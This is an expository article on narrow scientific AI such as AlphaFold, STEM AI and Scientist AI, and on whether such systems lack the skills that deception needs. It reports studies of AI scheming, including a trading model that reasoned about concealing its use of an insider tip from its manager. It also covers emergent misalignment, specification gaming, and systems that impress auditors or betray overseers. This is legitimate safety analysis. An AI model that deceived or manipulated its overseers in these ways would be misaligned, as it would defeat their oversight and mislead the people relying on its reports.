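# Narrow scientific AI systems that make discoveries without modeling other minds

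## Narrow scientific systems and the skills that deception needs

A narrow scientific system is an AI system that answers only one kind of scientific question, such as what shape a protein takes. Biologists use such systems to predict protein structures, mathematicians to find proofs, and chemists to search for new materials. These systems also matter to people who work on AI safety, because much of their worry is about AI deceiving the people in charge of it. Deceiving someone takes some grasp of what that person believes, which a program that predicts protein shapes doesn't seem to need. If so, some of what people hope to get from advanced AI may be available without the abilities that make deception possible, though researchers disagree about how much.

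The best-known narrow system is AlphaFold 2, from the AI company Google DeepMind, described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). The network takes a protein's sequence of amino acids, the units that make up the protein chain, and the sequences of related proteins. It returns a position in space for every atom heavier than hydrogen and an estimate of how reliable each part of the structure is. Neither the inputs nor the outputs include information about who is using the system or why.

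The same company built Co-Scientist on Gemini, a general-purpose model (a large model that learns from broad human text and serves many tasks). According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), a planning program breaks a scientist's research goal into steps and assigns them to specialized agents. One agent proposes hypotheses from the scientific literature, another criticizes them as a peer reviewer would, and a third runs a tournament in which simulated debates decide which ideas go forward. The scientist then gets a research proposal to review. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the work, mentions leukemia treatments that Co-Scientist proposed and that looked promising in cell lines. Unlike AlphaFold, which works with distances and angles, Co-Scientist has to produce arguments that a reader will find worth acting on, and it does so with a model trained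 on an enormous amount of human writing.

### What the terms mean

A model of other minds is a system's internal representation of what some agent believes, wants or will notice, used to predict that agent. When the agent is a person, the usual term is "human model", from *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant on why AI designers might want to avoid such models. Open-ended agency means choosing and pursuing one's own intermediate goals over many steps in a setting without fixed limits. A research agent with a web browser and a budget is far less limited than a chess program, which plans many moves ahead but can only do what the board and rules allow.

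Deception needs more care, because a false statement can have several causes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a chatbot telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence. The chatbot may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence. It may have access to mixed evidence but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief would serve. The output is the same in all three cases, but only the last is strategic deception, which means causing a false belief in someone because that belief serves a goal. Before applying the label, Shi and colleagues want evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the listener as a way to advance it, and chose its output on that basis.

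*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts an experiment that comes close to meeting that standard. Researchers gave a language model a stock portfolio to manage, a worried email from a manager and an insider tip. When they later asked the model to report to the manager, it sometimes stated in its written reasoning that it could not admit to using the tip and would write something that raised no suspicion.

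Some definitions of deception do not require intent. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, call a signal deceptive when it gives the receiver a belief that differs from the sender's own, and when the receiver's reasonable response to that belief could benefit the sender. This definition works well for auditors, who mostly see behavior. The stricter definition, which requires intent, is more useful for asking which abilities deception draws on, because it specifies something about the process inside the sender.

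An AI schemes when it strategically deceives its overseers, pretending to have the aims they want so that it can later pursue its own. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word a little more narrowly, for an AI that performs well in training to gain power later for itself or other AIs. Carlsmith says such an AI would need to understand that it is a model in training, have goals that extend past the current stretch of training, and believe that scoring well now will serve those goals. Meinke (2025), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, similarly lists goal-directedness, situational awareness and the ability to conclude that deception would help.

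Situational awareness is a system's knowledge that it is an AI, that it is being trained or tested, and by whom. It comes in degrees. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures*, puts video-game characters at the bottom of the scale. AlphaFold belongs there too. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, ranks somewhat higher. With the right prompt it could state that OpenAI had trained it, but it could not consistently predict text about its own design. Dogs also have some awareness of their situation, since they understand that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking. Cotra expected a future general "scientist model" to have much more than schoolchildren do, comparable to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading.

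### The component skills

Strategic deception is a bundle of skills, and ordinary research uses some of them too.

| Skill | Use in deception | Use in ordinary research |
|---|---|---|
| Representing another's beliefs | Choosing which false belief to aim for | Little in studying a molecule; a good deal in writing and persuading |
| Predicting what others will notice | Avoiding detection | Anticipating a reviewer's objections |
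| Keeping a false account consistent | Surviving follow-up questions | Keeping a long true account consistent, as in a proof |
| Planning over many steps | Holding to a strategy until it pays | Designing a series of experiments |
| Knowing one's own situation | Telling a test from real use | Knowing one's tools and their limits |

Planning is the clearest overlap between the skills that science and deception need. Chen and colleagues note that long-term planning is crucial to scientific research and also lets a system sustain a deception over time. They make a similar point about world-modeling, the ability to predict causes and effects, which helps a system make discoveries and estimate what a lie would gain. A scientific system's ability to plan well is therefore weak evidence that it could deceive anyone.

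The ability to represent beliefs is a more telling sign of whether a system can deceive. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) draws on a 1983 argument by the psychologist Heinz Wimmer and colleagues that deceiving someone requires making their false belief a sub-goal of one's own plan, and therefore understanding that others can be wrong. It also cites tests in which GPT-4 carried out deceptive strategies while a version of GPT-3 failed even in simple scenarios. Nobody has settled whether larger models, memorized examples or newer training methods explain the improvement.

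Studying a protein doesn't require the skills that deception needs, but working as a researcher does. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with ideas, runs the experiments and writes the paper. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a machine learning workshop, though the bar was modest, since the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions. Still, passing review depends on what reviewers believe, so a system could get better at it by improving the science or just by making its papers more convincing.

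### Narrow in knowledge, narrow in use

Two systems can do equally narrow jobs but have learned very different things. A system is narrow in knowledge if its training data contain almost nothing about people. AlphaFold, which learned from protein sequences and structures, is an example. A system is narrow only in use if it does one task but is built on a model that learned from general human text. An example is a language model that a company trains further to write formal proofs and uses for nothing else.

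A model learns a lot from training on general text. Cotra explains that a model that predicts only one kind of text, such as wedding announcements, can rely on memorized phrases, but a model that must predict many genres very accurately does better by learning what underlies them, including intuitive psychology. Later training on proofs changes the model's task but does not necessarily erase what it learned.

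The leftover knowledge can also affect behavior. In 2025, researchers discovered that after further training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a well-behaved language model starts praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to a "persona" structure, a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that exists before the extra training begins. Blocking those directions throughout the extra training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been trained on the insecure code produced misalignment at rates up to 45.4 percent.

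The insecure code in these experiments was harmful training material, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared when researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The result therefore doesn't show that training a model on proofs will make it hostile, but it does undermine the assumption that training on a narrow task affects only that task. A general model contains something like a repertoire of characters, and training on a single task can bring out one of them. AlphaFold has no human text from which to learn such a repertoire. A safety researcher can therefore infer little from the label "narrow" without knowing whether it refers to a general model trained further on one task or a system like AlphaFold.

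The definition needs the word "almost" because, as *Thoughts on Human Models* points out, even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. Likewise, the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures that AlphaFold learned from, reflects which proteins biologists chose to study. This gives a little information about human interests, but it is far from a record of what anyone believes.

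### Four questions to ask of any system

Since the label settles so little, it helps to put the same questions to every system:

1. Do its training data record people's thoughts or behavior?
2. Does its reward depend on what a person comes to believe?
3. Does the task require predicting an agent?
4. Can its outputs influence people, or its own training, over time?

Training data affects whether a system could have learned a model of other minds, and reward affects whether learning one would have improved its score. The effect of reward depends on the verifier, which is whatever decides that an output counts as a success. It may be a proof checker, a simulation, a laboratory measurement or a person. AlphaFold's training compares predicted atom positions with measured ones, so nobody's opinion affects the score. Cotra imagines training a general scientist model with human evaluators, who give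 a reward when they *believe* an answer is truthful. This rewards truthful answers as long as the evaluators' judgment is reliable, but if they make systematic errors, a convincing false answer can receive more reward than a true one.

A verifier without opinions does not guarantee good results. A system can still score well by meeting the literal instructions and success criteria of a task while missing its purpose, which is called specification gaming. Shi and colleagues for now classify this as a side effect of training rather than a strategy, though they think it could gradually become strategic as systems gain situational awareness.

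Sometimes the whole task is to predict an agent. Playing the board game Diplomacy well, for example, requires guessing what the other players intend. Studying a protein doesn't, because proteins have no intentions. Some tasks fall in between. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives the example of designing a city's transit system, which is a machine but whose purpose depends on how people travel.

The earlier questions have clear answers for AlphaFold, but the question about influence over time is harder. AlphaFold's predictions affect people, since biologists plan experiments around them. They also affected its own training. Jumper and colleagues used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and then trained a new network on both these and the measured structures.

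Whether that is worrying depends on whether training rewards the influence. Carlsmith recommends looking at the period over which training actually pushes a model to improve its results, which may be longer than what engineers call an episode. For AlphaFold, that period covers a single prediction. The score depends on where the network places the atoms, and training never rewarded a network for shaping its successor. Training could reward such influence in an agent whose reward depended on how a project turned out months later.

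### Two claims that are easy to confuse

People who cite AlphaFold in arguments about AI safety may be making either of two claims. The more modest one is that some valuable science needs no model of minds. One good example is enough to prove this, and AlphaFold looks like one. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the system's public database, which holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins. The work earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The usage figures come from the developer, but *AlphaFold* also cites an independent analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which suggests that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40 percent more novel experimental structures. Even if the system were much less useful than this evidence suggests, the modest claim would still hold.

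Chen and colleagues argue that advanced reasoning and deception are so entangled that nobody could remove deception without damaging reasoning. They may be right about general models, but the claim is too strong if applied to every system that does intellectually impressive work.

AlphaFold's success is only weak evidence for the more ambitious claim that narrow systems could replace general ones, because somebody still has to choose the question, specify it exactly and decide what to do with the answer. *Thoughts on Human Models* illustrates the difficulty by supposing that a system has completely solved theorem proving and asking how anyone would use it to bring about a better future. The essay also acknowledges that modeling people may be the best way to achieve high performance on many tasks, in which case developers who avoid it will fall behind those who do not.

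Supporters of the ambitious claim can start from Eric Drexler's proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, which Cotra mentions. In it, many specialized models divide up the work of research, and none plans well outside its own area. Carlsmith also thinks that much useful research on AI safety may not need AIs that pursue long-term goals. But a system that does only short tasks can still know a great deal about people, so avoiding long-term goals would remove only one ingredient of scheming. Defending full replacement would require going through the work of science piece by piece and showing that narrow systems, with people filling the gaps, could do enough of it at a competitive speed and cost. Google DeepMind combines general and narrow systems by letting Co-Scientist use AlphaFold as a tool, with the general model choosing the queries.

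## The case for scientific AI that does not model people

Most methods for making AI safe involve teaching it about people. To do what its users want, a system has to learn what that is, usually from their choices, ratings and instructions. A few researchers have argued instead for building powerful systems that know a great deal about the physical world and as little as possible about the people in it. They have in mind systems far more capable than AlphaFold. They disagree about how to keep such a system ignorant of people and whether it would be useful enough to justify building it.

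### Keeping minds out of the model

*Behaviorist genie*, a page on Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment, describes an early version of the idea. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an advanced AI that does limited tasks for a user. "Behaviorist" alludes to B. F. Skinner and other psychologists who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads. A behaviorist genie could understand materials and machines in full depth but could represent minds only through simple models its designers had approved. It might predict that a pedestrian will walk around a hole without representing what the pedestrian thinks of the machine that dug it.

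Limiting a scientific AI to crude models of minds might ease several problems at once. The system would find it harder to manipulate its programmers. It would be less likely to simulate a person in so much detail that the simulation could suffer, which Bostrom calls mind crime. It would also have more trouble redesigning itself, or modeling a distant hostile superintelligence closely enough to come under its influence.

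Arbital sketches two ways to build such a system. In one, the AI may be able to rewrite its own code, and a detector sends any modeling problem that might come to involve a mind to a restricted set of approved mind-models. This would take a "nonperson predicate", a test that certifies that a computation is not a person. The test would have to cover every hypothesis the system could consider and leave no loopholes, yet still pass enough harmless computations for the system to work. Another such test would have to screen the system's subprograms and its changes to itself. The system would also need to recognize every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things humans affect, such as traffic, prices and most of the Earth's surface. Excluding alien civilizations might be easier, since nobody can see any and leaving them out should not affect the rest of the system's model of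 the world. All of these limits would have to stay in place as the system modified itself.

The other design starts from an AI that runs a known algorithm, cannot improve itself, and has only the abilities its makers chose to give it. Such a system would start with limited kinds of models, so the main job would be to keep it from creating models of humans somewhere else. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the system studied it and never approve programmer psychology. Arbital warns that this would take constant vigilance, especially if the system tried to open a new human-modeling domain every second and a person had to check each one.

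AlphaFold looks much more like the second design. Its developers fixed its inputs and outputs, and it cannot take up a new subject. They did not need a nonperson predicate to build it. The hard requirements arise when designers want a system that chooses its own subjects but never models people.

### Audits the system has not studied for

Kumar and Garrabrant's essay *Thoughts on Human Models* gives the fullest argument for building AI that does not model people, and it begins with the problem of checking an AI's work. In their example, an advanced AI designs the transit system for a new city. Its makers are not certain that it is safe, so they test it on made-up data, then on stranger made-up data, and read the designs along with the supporting arguments and metrics. Everything looks reasonable. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the makers' confidence should depend on whether the system learned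 about people. If it knows only about transit, a design that looks good probably does so because it is good, but if it also knows what people approve of, that knowledge may account for some of the design's appeal.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose one design in five is good, and good designs look good to the auditors 90 percent of the time. Bad designs look good only 5 percent of the time, because the system has no idea what impresses auditors. The probability that a good-looking design is really good is then

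(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 0.82.

Now suppose the system has learned what impresses people, and its bad designs look good 60 percent of the time. Nothing else changes, but the probability becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27.

The auditors are as careful as before and see more designs they like, but nearly three out of four of those designs are bad.

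The calculation assumes that both systems produce good designs at the same rate, which might not be true. A system that models people might design better transit, since it could account for how much passengers hate changing trains. With the same invented numbers, it would have to produce good designs 75 percent of the time, up from 20, before a good-looking design from it was as trustworthy as one from the system that doesn't model people. That would be a large improvement, though perhaps not an impossible one.

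Hiring more auditors would help little if the same tricks work on all of them, but a different kind of check would help more. Suppose the city runs a passenger simulation that also passes 90 percent of good designs and 5 percent of bad ones, whether or not they look good to people. A design that passes both checks is good with probability 0.87, even when the system can impress the auditors. The argument is therefore strongest where human judgment is the only check available. It matters less for a predicted protein structure, which a laboratory can measure, although systems can also exploit flaws in automatic checkers.

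Avoiding human models does not remove the problem entirely. When auditors reject a bad design, engineers adjust the system, and after many rounds they may end up with a version whose faults the auditors happen to miss. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only when people stop to revise the system, whereas in a system that models people it acts during the search for every design. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, so that a higher score is weaker evidence of whether the student knows the subject.

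### Bugs and accidental minds

Kumar and Garrabrant next consider ordinary programming mistakes. Engineers may build a system slightly different from the one they intended, so Kumar and Garrabrant want those slightly different systems to be safe too. They think such mistakes are worse when the system has knowledge of people. Their toy example is a sign error in the objective. A system meant to maximize the number of solved puzzles would then leave puzzles unsolved, while one meant to maximize human satisfaction would try to make people miserable.

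Other bugs could lead a system to do things its makers would want to stop, and a good psychological model would help it guess which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to what it does. Kumar and Garrabrant describe human modeling as very close to manipulation "in design space", meaning that a small change to the design could turn one into the other. If a system accurately represents what people value and acts to protect it, outsiders could also try to influence the system by threatening those things.

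Two more worries depend on how closely a model of a person resembles a person. One is mind crime, which means harming simulated people who are detailed enough to matter morally. The other is that a system might contain agents that nobody meant to build, because predicting a goal-directed reasoner's behavior can turn into a search through possible reasoners, some of which have goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modeling makes such agents only slightly more likely. Nobody knows how detailed a model must be before either worry applies, so both are weaker grounds for a policy than the audit argument.

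In 2019, nearly all engineering work on AI safety had human models built in. Training by debate, for instance, has AIs argue in front of a human judge. Most of the work that avoided human models was theoretical. In their essay, Kumar and Garrabrant asked only that some engineers try working without them, perhaps by training AIs in computer-generated virtual worlds instead of on human text and video. They also advised developers to decide early whether human modeling is a good idea, and then either do it very well or not do it at all.

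### STEM AI

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internal workings, to check that the model was not reasoning about anything outside those subjects.

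| Criterion | What it asks | Verdict on STEM AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Would people like a model that really pursued the training objective? | Probably not, at the extreme of performance |
| Inner alignment | Does training produce a model that pursues that objective? | Unclear, since a sandbox alone is not enough |
| Training competitiveness | Can a leading team afford this training without losing its lead? | Depends on how hard science is for machine learning compared with language or robotics |
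| Performance competitiveness | Can the result do the jobs people want advanced AI for? | One of the biggest sticking points, unless those jobs are mainly scientific |

Hubinger's reason for the first verdict is that the best possible problem-solver, even if it only solved equations, would probably have instrumental goals, which are subgoals that help with almost any aim. For example, more computers would help it solve more problems, but people want those computers too. STEM AI might still be safe overall if developers could prevent such goals from forming in practice, and Hubinger thought the absence of human models could make this significantly easier.

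The sandbox has a gap, however. A model that considers only scientific problems could create other models that might consider things outside the sandbox. Hubinger suggested that developers could either try to prevent the model from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or allow only myopic searches, which aim at the current answer and ignore what happens afterward. Arbital's second design has the same problem, and Arbital proposed combining the restriction on human models with a general ban on building subagents. The gap matters most for systems that write software or train networks. A network that only outputs atom positions cannot build a successor, although the engineers who run it could.

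Hubinger thought that using STEM AI to solve problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could bring economic gains that easily exceed those from any other form of advanced AI, and could help cure major diseases. If people want advanced AI mostly for these purposes, STEM AI might be a perfectly acceptable substitute. It would be a poor substitute if they want the first advanced AI to help make the next one safe.

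### What the restriction costs

Garrabrant later debated the idea with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a transcript of their conversation. Shah's main counterargument is about oversight. One way to stop an AI from learning bad habits of thought is to have people examine its reasoning and reward the sound steps. But a system rewarded this way will probably learn about its examiners, because that helps it satisfy them. Developers who want to avoid human models would therefore have to give up a tool that, in Shah's view, could make AI much safer.

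Shah had first claimed that a system's knowledge of people depends mainly on its task and hardly at all on who trains it, but he revised this after Garrabrant's replies. Grades on the answers to physics problems reveal little about the people who give them, while grades on the reasoning reveal more. Using a number he admitted to making up, Shah suggested that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten. In a system for sales or marketing, it might add 1 percent, because the job is already about people.

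Garrabrant answered that these are two different risks and that somebody should work on each. A system that learns to reason without human guidance may think in alien ways that nobody can follow, while one that learns under human guidance may become able to manipulate its guides. Garrabrant did not claim to know which risk is worse, but considered the second much more neglected because so few people were trying to avoid human models.

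By then Garrabrant also had a better argument than any in the 2019 essay. Someone inspecting a network might one day be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. Telling a sincere attempt to understand people from an attempt to manipulate them looks far harder, because both draw on the same knowledge. If developers forbid all modeling of people, they at least have a rule whose violation an inspector might be able to detect. The proposal therefore depends on transparency tools, and on how much better they would be at the first task than the second.

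Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to spot in a system that already models people, but was more optimistic about oversight and estimated that the approach with oversight was more than a hundred times more likely to work. Shah also expected a system's ignorance of people to stop protecting its overseers as it became more capable. A somewhat superhuman science system could not easily betray its overseers, because it would need a model of them to do so. A vastly superhuman one with goals would seek resources and start learning about the outside world to get them, and it could then learn about people quickly. Garrabrant did not want anyone to rely forever on AI that does not model people. Both thought this approach would probably fail, but they disagreed about whether anything else was likely to do better. Garrabrant was pessimistic about every plan and wanted to keep this one available.

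A different objection is that nobody can keep information about people out completely, since even abstract puzzles carry traces of their designers. *Thoughts on Human Models* calls this the problem of implicit human models, and argues that more information is likely to leak in when designers choose puzzles to stand in for problems that people care about. In the conversation, Shah proposed rating human modeling on a scale from 0 to 10, and Garrabrant agreed that the test should not be whether any trace of information is present. The kind of information also seems to matter. A theorem prover might learn that the problems people set tend to have short answers, which would help it guess an answer but not predict when a reviewer will stop reading carefully.

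Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, made the bluntest criticism in a comment on the Arbital page. He thought it would be shocking if people accepted such a massive loss of effectiveness for safety, and that they would do so only in a very well-coordinated world where every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. If an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, he argued, it already has a "super scary bug" that will probably show up some other way.

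The second half of the comment is hard to dismiss, because ignorance would only hide such a fault. The best reply, drawn from the argument about bugs, is that engineers who do not know which faults their system has may still prefer that it lack the knowledge that would make a fault catastrophic, much as a laboratory keeps dangerous chemicals apart without expecting a fire. The strength of the complaint about lost usefulness depends on what developers are restricting. Removing knowledge of people from a general-purpose assistant would ruin it, but AlphaFold loses little or nothing by lacking it. When Garrabrant wondered whether AI could do superhuman science without human models, Shah named AlphaFold as proof that it sometimes can. Shah would still have bet against training an AI to do scientific reasoning in general that way, because learning to reason from humans is so much easier than learning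 it from scratch.

### Scientist AI

All of these proposals limit what a system knows. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting its goals instead. The paper treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). It mentions narrowing an AI's knowledge to a single field, which reduces its intelligence, as one way to limit risk. The paper's own proposal, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and allows almost no actions beyond answering questions. The system gives its answers as probabilities derived from theories that explain its data.

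In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues propose a system that would explain everything "from the motion of particles to human and AI behavior". It would therefore know a great deal about people, unlike a behaviorist genie, which is an AI designed not to model minds. Bengio and colleagues reply that a scientist can model an agent without being one, and that a good model of deception would help the system detect it in other AIs.

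The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, the organization behind the project, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* LawZero is still building the system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the latest form of the theory. Its central part is a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, with an answer of 0.05.

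Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor from developing goals. In the first, contextualization, engineers record most of the training text as claims by somebody, with a source and date, and reserve plain factual statements for things like measurements and proofs. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would start to repeat them, whereas the Predictor should only learn more about the people who make them. It has to estimate separately whether each claim is true. The Predictor is meant to explain human writing, including its persuasion and self-interest, without learning to imitate it. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but do not yet have a finished algorithm for it.

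The second feature is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause in the world. Its score comes only from a fixed set of data. A predictor rewarded for real-world accuracy might learn to make its predictions come true, much as a player who bets against his own team can win the bet by playing badly. The Predictor can still predict what would follow if it gave a certain answer, but its training does not favor one outcome over another.

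The 2026 paper also contains a safety theorem. It groups possible Predictors into bands with about the same training score and calls a Predictor dangerous if, even behind its safety filter, it would raise the risk of a specified harm above a threshold. The theorem then states that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training could multiply this share. If one Predictor in a million were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most 100, the risk would be at most one in 10,000. These figures are invented. Bengio and colleagues argue that R and C are small but do not measure them for a real system. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many wrong safety judgments that fit together across many questions and users, and few random networks would produce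 such a pattern. They expect C to be small because training gives no signal that would lead toward that pattern.

The weak point is the assumption that a model can predict without planning. Hubinger doubted this in 2020, while discussing a related proposal. A model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent?" probably has to search for that action, which would mean it contains a planner. Bengio and colleagues accept that a hidden planner could form in the Predictor's weights and that some of its knowledge might never be expressed in words. They again argue that such a planner would need a long run of coordinated errors to do harm, and that training makes this improbable.

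Trusting the two approaches therefore means accepting different claims. STEM AI is meant to use data that don't record people's behavior, for a task that doesn't require predicting an agent, and outsiders can check this fairly well by going through the training data. Scientist AI does use data about people's behavior and has to predict agents, so it relies on never earning reward for what people come to believe. That is a claim about what training does inside a network, which is much harder to check. But Scientist AI could help with questions that involve people, such as whether a policy will cut carbon emissions, and could act as a guard over other AIs.

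### Dangers that need no deception

A system that does not model people's beliefs can still give dangerous answers. A model of how molecules bind can help a chemist design a medicine or a poison. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues listed ways to misuse Scientist AI, including bioweapons, better explosives and tailored propaganda. Only the propaganda clearly depends on understanding people, so STEM AI would be little help with that but might be as useful as Scientist AI for making the weapons.

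A system that does not model people also lacks one defense against misuse. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would. Before releasing that number, the surrounding program has the Predictor estimate how likely the release is to lead to harm, compared with giving no answer. The chance of harm is 30 percent, so the program withholds the prediction. To estimate that chance, the Predictor has to predict what the user will do with the answer, and a system with no model of people could not. The owners of such a system would have to control who uses it or put a separate filter in front of it.

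Scientist AI will also need access controls. Fornasiere and colleagues say that its owners must restrict who can use it, and suggest that a public version should refuse questions about how agents would behave. Otherwise a user could ask what an expert chemist would do in the user's position. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next, doing it and reporting the result. The 2026 safety argument does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the Predictor, and LawZero is already researching agentic extensions. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that technical measures alone cannot deal with misuse and that laws and treaties will also be needed.

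Hubinger warned that a successful STEM AI could be dangerous even if every user meant well, because it would speed up technology in general, including the technology for building other AIs. A better material for computer chips, for example, would help both careful and careless developers. Since STEM AI could not do research on aligning AI with people, it might leave the world with much more powerful AI and no better idea of how to make it safe. Hubinger suggested using it to develop inventions that could help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer), but was unsure whether this was possible or would help.

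## Protein-structure predictors

Biologists have been using AlphaFold 2 since 2021, whereas nobody has built a behaviorist genie or a STEM AI. AlphaFold 2's design is public, so anyone can trace how it processes a protein and check whether any step uses information about people.

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, such as MENFQKVEKI, with one letter for each amino acid in the chain. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, cite a 1969 estimate by the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal that a chain of only 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. Trying them all, even at ten trillion a second, would take longer than the age of the universe.

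### Searching for related sequences

AlphaFold 2 starts by using standard software to compare a protein's amino-acid sequence with billions of others in databases. The software picks out sequences that seem to come from related proteins and lines them up so that corresponding positions share a column. One of the databases, which Jumper and colleagues built, covers about 2.2 billion sequences, many of them from soil and seawater samples. The software also looks for measured structures of related proteins, though AlphaFold 2 does nearly as well without them.

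The lined-up sequences contain a clue about shape. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein, one with a positive charge and one with a negative charge, and their attraction helps hold the fold together. A mutation that reverses one charge may ruin the protein unless a second mutation reverses the other. Over millions of years, the surviving versions will tend to show both changes or neither. Here is an invented example with four related proteins:

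| Protein | Position 12 | Position 30 | Position 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | − |
| B | + | − | − |
| C | − | + | + |
| D | − | − | + |

Each column is half positive and half negative. If positions 12 and 47 varied independently, each of the four possible combinations would turn up a quarter of the time. Instead, two combinations turn up half the time each and the other two never do. Mutual information, a standard measure of dependence, adds up p(x,y) × log₂[p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))] over the combinations that occur:

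- positions 12 and 47: 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit
- positions 12 and 30: 4 × 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.25) = 0 bits

The charge at position 12 predicts the charge at position 47 but provides no information about position 30. Positions 12 and 47 may well touch, even though they are 35 places apart on the chain.

Four sequences are far too few in practice, since A and B might look alike only because they share a recent ancestor. AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate with fewer than about 30 related sequences and gains little from more than 100. During training, its designers hid or changed some letters in the lined-up sequences and had the network restore them, rather than giving it a formula like the one above. To restore the letters well, the network had to learn which positions change together and which similarities are due to ancestry.

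### From letters to atoms

The network then works with two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the protein. The other has an entry for every pair of positions, so a protein of 384 amino acids needs 147,456 entries. The numbers in each entry come to represent how that pair of amino acids is arranged in space relative to each other.

A stack of 48 processing blocks, called the Evoformer, repeatedly updates both tables. In each block, the network combines pairs of columns from the sequence table, adds up the results over all the sequences, and uses the totals to revise the pair table. This is a learned version of the comparison between positions 12 and 47. The network then uses the pair table to help update the sequence table. If positions 12 and 47 now look close together, the network can give column 47 more weight when it updates column 12.

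The pair table also has to describe a structure that can exist in three dimensions. If position 12 is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) from position 47, and position 47 is 6 ångströms from position 80, then positions 12 and 80 cannot be more than 11 ångströms apart. The Evoformer therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of every triangle that includes it, which pushes the table toward distances that are consistent with each other.

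Next, the structure module turns the tables into coordinates. It starts with every amino acid at the same point, facing the same way, and then moves and rotates each one as a separate rigid piece. It can break the chain temporarily, which lets it correct one region without moving the rest. The whole network then runs again with its own output as an extra input. At the end, a conventional physics program corrects impossible bonds, which makes the structure more realistic but no more accurate overall.

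During training, a loss function scores each prediction against an experimentally measured structure. A protein has no natural up or down, so the program first lines up the two structures on a single amino acid and measures how far each predicted atom is from its true position. It repeats this for the other amino acids and averages the distances, capping each one so that a few large errors do not dominate. The method also catches mirror images, which have the right distances between atoms but the wrong shape.

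### The confidence score

AlphaFold 2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score predicts how well the structure will do on a standard accuracy test, which checks whether the distances between nearby atoms match the measured ones. The program can run that test during training because it has the measured structure. Training penalizes the network for scores that are too high, such as 90 for a region that deserves 50, and for scores that are too low.

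Jumper and colleagues checked the scores on 10,795 protein chains with structures newer than any in the training data. The line that best fitted the results was

actual accuracy = 0.997 × confidence − 1.17,

so a protein with an average confidence of 90 had an actual accuracy of about 88.6. Individual proteins were scattered around that line, with a correlation of 0.76.

A chatbot that learns from human ratings may come to sound sure because raters like answers that sound sure. AlphaFold 2 could not have learned this, because its training never included biologists' reactions. Its confidence score can still be wrong, but training did not push it toward whatever biologists find convincing, which was the danger in the transit example.

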